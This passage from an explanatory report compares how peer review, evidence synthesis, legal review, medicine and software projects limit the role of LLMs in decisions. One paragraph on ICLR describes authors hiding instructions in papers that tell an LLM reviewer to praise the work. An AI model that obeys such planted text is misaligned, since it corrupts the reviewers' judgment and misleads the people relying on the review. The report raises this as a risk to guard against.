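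Managers who set such targets do need to limit the backlog, which harms applicants too. The sensor team can't hire anyone while its file waits. But the funder can plan for the hours without counting each reviewer's files. It can set the number of applications per reviewer based on how long a proper review takes, allow extra time for overrides, and track the backlog for the whole team. If reviewers still don't have enough time, the funder should send fewer applications to human review.

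## Protocols in use in peer review, evidence synthesis, legal review, medicine and software

Scientific conferences, law firms, clinics and software projects have already had to decide which parts of a review an LLM may do. Nearly all leave the final decision to a person. They differ in how much the machine may contribute before that person forms a view, and few have tested whether their rules lead to better decisions.

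### Conferences that limit the reviewer's use of LLMs

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned LLMs, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers give a paper to an LLM that met certain privacy conditions, ask it to explain concepts or find related work, and have it polish the finished review. Reviewers could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

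In the conference's example of Policy B, the reviewer reads the paper herself and asks the LLM about anything she doesn't understand. She then stops using the LLM and writes her own summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, her judgment and three main reasons for it. She returns to the LLM only after that, for help with the wording. This resembles the "written view first" sequence, except that the model never gives a verdict to compare with hers.

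The ban on summaries is the strictest part of Policy B, and it would rule out the half-page summary that the funder's reviewer receives. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that summarising conflicts with their aim of keeping human assessment central. Their concern is reasonable, because whoever summarises the arsenic-sensor application decides whether to mention the missing permit.

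ICML chose two policies because its members disagreed. In a survey answered by 74 past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban on LLM use and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would require a ban for their own papers. ICML therefore let authors insist on Policy A, the ban, and matched their papers with reviewers who had accepted it. The organisers could also assign some reviewers to a policy at random, to find out whether LLM use changed the scores and to correct for any difference.

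Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A used an LLM anyway, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, authors nominated on a submission to review other people's papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, though the first version of the announcement wrongly linked all 506 to the rejected papers.

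The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. They found the violations with an automated check, and a person then inspected every flagged review. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. They acknowledge that the check may catch only the most careless users, so the 1% is a minimum.

These numbers show that some people break a rule they have chosen to accept, but they don't measure the quality of the reviews, which the organisers expressly did not judge. Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. Policy B is harder to enforce, because the conference can't easily tell whether a reviewer asked an LLM to explain a theorem or to find the paper's flaws.

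In 2026, ICLR instead required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM, protect the paper's confidentiality and take responsibility for everything in the review, including any false claims the model makes. The conference can reject a reviewer's own submissions for breaking these rules. The organisers warn against having an LLM write a review from scratch, but their rules don't clearly forbid it if the reviewer discloses it, checks the content and keeps the paper confidential.

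ICLR also has a rule about authors who hide instructions in a paper telling an LLM to praise it. The conference treats this as attempted collusion, and a reviewer who submits the resulting praise shares the blame. Applicants could hide instructions in the same way, so the funder's software should check applications for text that a human reader can't see.

### Adding a machine's review to the human ones

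The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave AI a larger role at its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review, which had no score or recommendation. AAAI told its reviewers that only people would decide which papers advanced to the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could reply to the AI review, and reviewers and senior committee members then discussed all the reviews before making a final decision.

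The system first used separate prompts to examine a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one error that an LLM had inserted. The system caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that examined significance had caught 53% of those, so some of its findings were lost when the system compiled the final review. A funder that builds its evidence sheet in several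 steps should check for the same loss.

The test measured how often the system caught errors, but not how often it objected to something that was right. In the conference's survey, which drew 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to make too much of minor issues. A common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

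Human reviewers may not be good at catching errors either. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes a 1998 experiment in which journal reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% of reviewers found none. In later studies, training helped only a little, and the improvement was gone within six months. The funder can't compare these results directly with the 63.9%, since the papers and errors were different, but the findings support its plan to repeat reviewers' practice before each round.

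About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered reported that an AI review had changed their evaluation. The others may have already noticed the problems the AI review raised, or ignored it. People who chose to answer may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't, and they knew which reviews came from the AI. Since every paper received an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the reviews led the conference to accept better papers.

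An experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is designed to make a fairer comparison. For each paper, it randomly assigns a consenting reviewer to work alone, to use an LLM with little guidance, or to use one with structured guidance. Senior members of the committee assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. This could show which method produces better reviews, though the assessors might overrate reviews that are persuasively written.

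The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, keeps the evaluator's first opinion separate from the model's. Under its policy, *AI/LLM use in evaluations*, evaluators should do at least eight hours of human work. They may use an LLM to look something up in the paper or to run checks that would be impractical by hand, but the policy discourages them from using one for ratings or an overall evaluation. After they submit, The Unjournal aims to show them an LLM's evaluation of the paper and a check of their own report against the paper. They may then revise their report if they are confident the LLM has found an important misunderstanding, and they must note the change.

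This is the closest real example of a reviewer committing to a view first, and the notes on revisions would let the organisation study how often the LLM helped. It hasn't published such results and describes the policy as still evolving. The method would take too long for the funder to use on every application. At eight hours each, 400 applications would take 3,200 hours instead of 200. The funder might have time to use it on the few contested applications that go to a second reviewer.

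### Evidence synthesis

A *systematic review* gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Normally two people independently screen the abstracts, and then the full texts, against fixed criteria. If they disagree, they discuss the study or ask a third person to decide. This arrangement makes it easy to replace one screener with an LLM.

The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), which Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews backed in a joint statement in 2025. Under that statement, the people who conduct a review remain responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. They must make sure AI does not undermine the review's rigour, and report any AI that makes or suggests judgments. The team therefore has to justify its use of a second screener for its own review question.

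Some evidence favours giving an LLM this role. Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine* (2025) summarises a test on ten published reviews. With a carefully developed prompt, models kept 97.7% of the relevant abstracts and excluded 85.2% of the irrelevant ones. With a simple prompt, they kept only 49.0% of the relevant ones. In earlier research, a single human screener kept 86.6% of the relevant abstracts and excluded 79.2% of the irrelevant ones.

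The human figures come from other studies, so this was not a direct comparison. The test also treated the original teams' final decisions as correct, so if the model found a relevant study that the teams had missed, that would count as an error.

Suppose these rates apply to a team with 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. A person working alone would miss about 13 relevant studies. If the person's and the LLM's mistakes are independent, both would miss fewer than one on average. But they would disagree on roughly 1,460 abstracts, which someone would have to settle. Two human screeners would disagree on 1,640, so the LLM saves one person's reading without creating more disputes.

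The difficulty is in settling disagreements between the human screener and the LLM. The LLM would vote to keep about 590 abstracts that the human voted to reject, and only 13 of those would be relevant. Someone who has just rejected 44 of these in a row may not read the next one carefully, even though finding those 13 studies is the reason for having a second screener. A badly written abstract can also mislead both screeners.

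The Vector Institute also suggests using an LLM to screen abstracts before any person does, which could reduce human screening by 66% to 95%. This saves more time, but nobody would see the abstracts that the LLM removed, so no reviewer could disagree with it and reveal its mistakes. Lawyers have a standard way to deal with this problem.

### Legal review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, and a large company may have hundreds of thousands to search. Lawyers write the criteria for relevance, and software such as Relativity's predicts which documents meet them. People usually read the documents the software keeps, partly to remove confidential communications with lawyers, but they may never read the rest.

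To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, the legal team draws a random sample from the discarded documents and has lawyers read it. The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that is relevant. Suppose the software discards 80,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers confirm that 16,000 of the 20,000 it kept are relevant. They read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones.

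1. The elusion rate is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%.
2. Applied to all 80,000 discarded documents, this gives about 800 missed documents.
3. The search therefore found 16,000 of about 16,800 relevant documents. Its *recall*, the share of relevant documents found, is about 95%.

Based on the sample, the true elusion rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.6%, which would put recall at about 92% to 97%.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the software had found only 400 relevant documents, the same 1% would still mean about 800 missed ones, and recall would be 33%. A funder that samples its unreviewed applications could make a similar mistake. Even if only 1% of its automatic rejections are wrong, the number of good applications it lost could be large compared with the number it funded.

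The lawyers who read the sample can also make mistakes. If they recognise only three quarters of the relevant documents, the 15 they found imply 20, and the estimate of missed documents rises from 800 to about 1,070. In 2018, the court in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* adopted a protocol to check for this. For reviews that combined software with human reading, an expert had to examine 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The expert did not know which group a document came from, so the check covered the human reviewers as well as the software.

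When a lawyer disagrees with the software about a sampled document, the lawyer's decision counts. The team can look for a pattern in the mistakes, change the criteria and run the search again, but it then needs a new sample. If the other side thinks the search was inadequate, it can take the dispute to the judge. The funder's applicants have no comparable access to sampling results unless the funder publishes them.

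### Medicine

The clinical assistant that Penda Health developed for its clinics in Nairobi lets the clinician act first. When she finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record to an LLM. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that she can ignore, while a red alert opens automatically and she must acknowledge it before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it without anyone else's approval.

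Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The team later considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

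*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a study of the assistant that Penda and OpenAI ran in early 2025. Penda gave the assistant to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the assistant rated a sample of the records. During the main study period, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

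These are large effects for a tool that leaves the decision to the clinician, but the physicians rated only the written records, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. When two physicians rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

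Penda checked whether clinicians were responding to alerts by tracking the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. In the first month, clinicians with the assistant had a similar rate to colleagues whose records the model checked without showing them the result. Penda then coached clinicians, told each one how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the assistant well. The rate among clinicians with the assistant fell to about 20%, compared with 40% among those without it.

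The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, though both figures have wide uncertainty. Penda fixed some technical delays during that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

Ranking clinicians by this measure is risky because a clinician who correctly ignores a red alert gets a worse score. The physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in only 46% of the cases left in red. They also found one in 21% of the cases left in green, so a green tick did not rule out an error. For decisions about which tests to order, the colours gave no useful information, with error rates of 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

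The later randomised trial at Penda's clinics found no significant difference in treatment failure but did not rule out a modest benefit. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* also reports that clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. These better records did not lead to a clear benefit for patients within 14 days, perhaps because treatment failed in only about 2% of cases.

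An expert panel in the same trial examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to follow good advice in full, because bad alerts and full compliance were both too rare to account for them. This somewhat supports Penda's pressure on clinicians to act on alerts. But the funder should copy that pressure only if it has checked its own alerts as thoroughly, and it should judge reviewers by whether their responses were right.

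### Software

Volunteers and employees maintain the compiler for the Rust programming language and review every proposed change to its code. In August 2026, five of the project's teams adopted rules on LLMs. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains that a polished proposal no longer shows that its author put in effort and understood the code. The project had 1,281 open proposals at the time and too few people to review them. Nelson also argues that a reviewer's work is mostly deciding whether a change is a good idea, which finding bugs does not settle.

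The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows an LLM to review code, but only as advice, so teams can't accept or reject a change based on its review alone. An LLM that posts reviews needs a maintainer's approval and its own clearly marked account. Its comments can't block a change until a human reviewer endorses them, and that reviewer is then responsible for the objection.

The endorsement rule would suit the funder well. If the model flags a budget as too high, the flag would have no effect until the reviewer had checked it and adopted the objection as her own. Any disagreement would then be between the reviewer and the applicant, who can both explain themselves, and the reviewer couldn't defend a rejection by pointing to the software.

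The project is stricter about code that an LLM has written. The author must disclose it and find a reviewer who has agreed in advance to review it. Both must fully understand the code, and it must have thorough tests. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers not to rely on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer, because LLMs sometimes prefer their own output. It also suggests keeping LLM-written code out of parts of the compiler where mistakes are hard to recognize. The funder could likewise consider how hard a mistake would be to recognize when deciding which questions a person must always answer.

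If LLMs created more than half of the changes accepted in a six-week period, the project stops accepting new LLM-created changes for at least ten days, and until their share falls below half. The pause is meant to make people discuss how the experiment is going. It also limits how much unfamiliar code can build up before anyone asks whether reviewers still understand it.

The Rust teams admit that they can't enforce many of these rules. They want to make people choose between following a clear rule and knowingly breaking it, and they tell reviewers not to go looking for violations or treat writing style as evidence. This approach is gentler than ICML's enforcement and less likely to produce false accusations, but it depends more on contributors' honesty. The teams plan to collect information on whether contributors learn and return, but have not yet published results.

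LLVM, another compiler project, has a simpler rule. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything an LLM produced before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. The person who benefits from the LLM's speed therefore does the first check. A funder could likewise ask the employee who is responsible for the prompt to read a batch of the model's output before reviewers see it.

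Many coding *agents*, LLMs that can run commands and edit files, ask the programmer for permission before each potentially risky action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It warned that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many, and introduced a mode in which software decides many of the requests for them.

Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a user who refused 70 could have stopped all 10 or none of them. To find out which, a developer would have to include requests it knew were dangerous, in a setting where approving them did no damage. The developer could also let the agent act without asking where it can do little harm, which would leave the user more time for the remaining requests.

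### The fields compared

| Field | Authority | Sequence | Record | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Human reviewers and committee members decide | ICML bans LLMs or keeps them out of the judgment; AAAI adds an AI review beside the human ones; The Unjournal shows the LLM's evaluation after the person submits | ICLR and The Unjournal require disclosure; The Unjournal also requires notes on revisions | Checks for banned use at ICML; seeded errors and a survey at AAAI; a randomised experiment at NeurIPS |
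| Evidence synthesis | The review team decides and remains responsible | Two screeners judge separately, then someone settles their disagreements | The team reports any AI that makes or suggests judgments | Comparison with the decisions in published reviews |
| Legal review | Lawyers decide, and a judge can settle disputes | The software sorts first; lawyers read what it keeps and a sample of the rest | Lawyers' decisions on documents, and the sampling results | Random samples of discarded documents, sometimes with a blind expert |
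| Medicine (Penda Health) | The clinician decides, even after a red alert | The clinician acts first, then the model comments | The patient's record and the model's alerts | Randomised studies, expert ratings and patient outcomes |
| Software (Rust) | Human reviewers decide | An LLM may comment at any time, but a person must endorse its objection before it counts | Disclosure, and a label on LLM-created changes | No published results yet |
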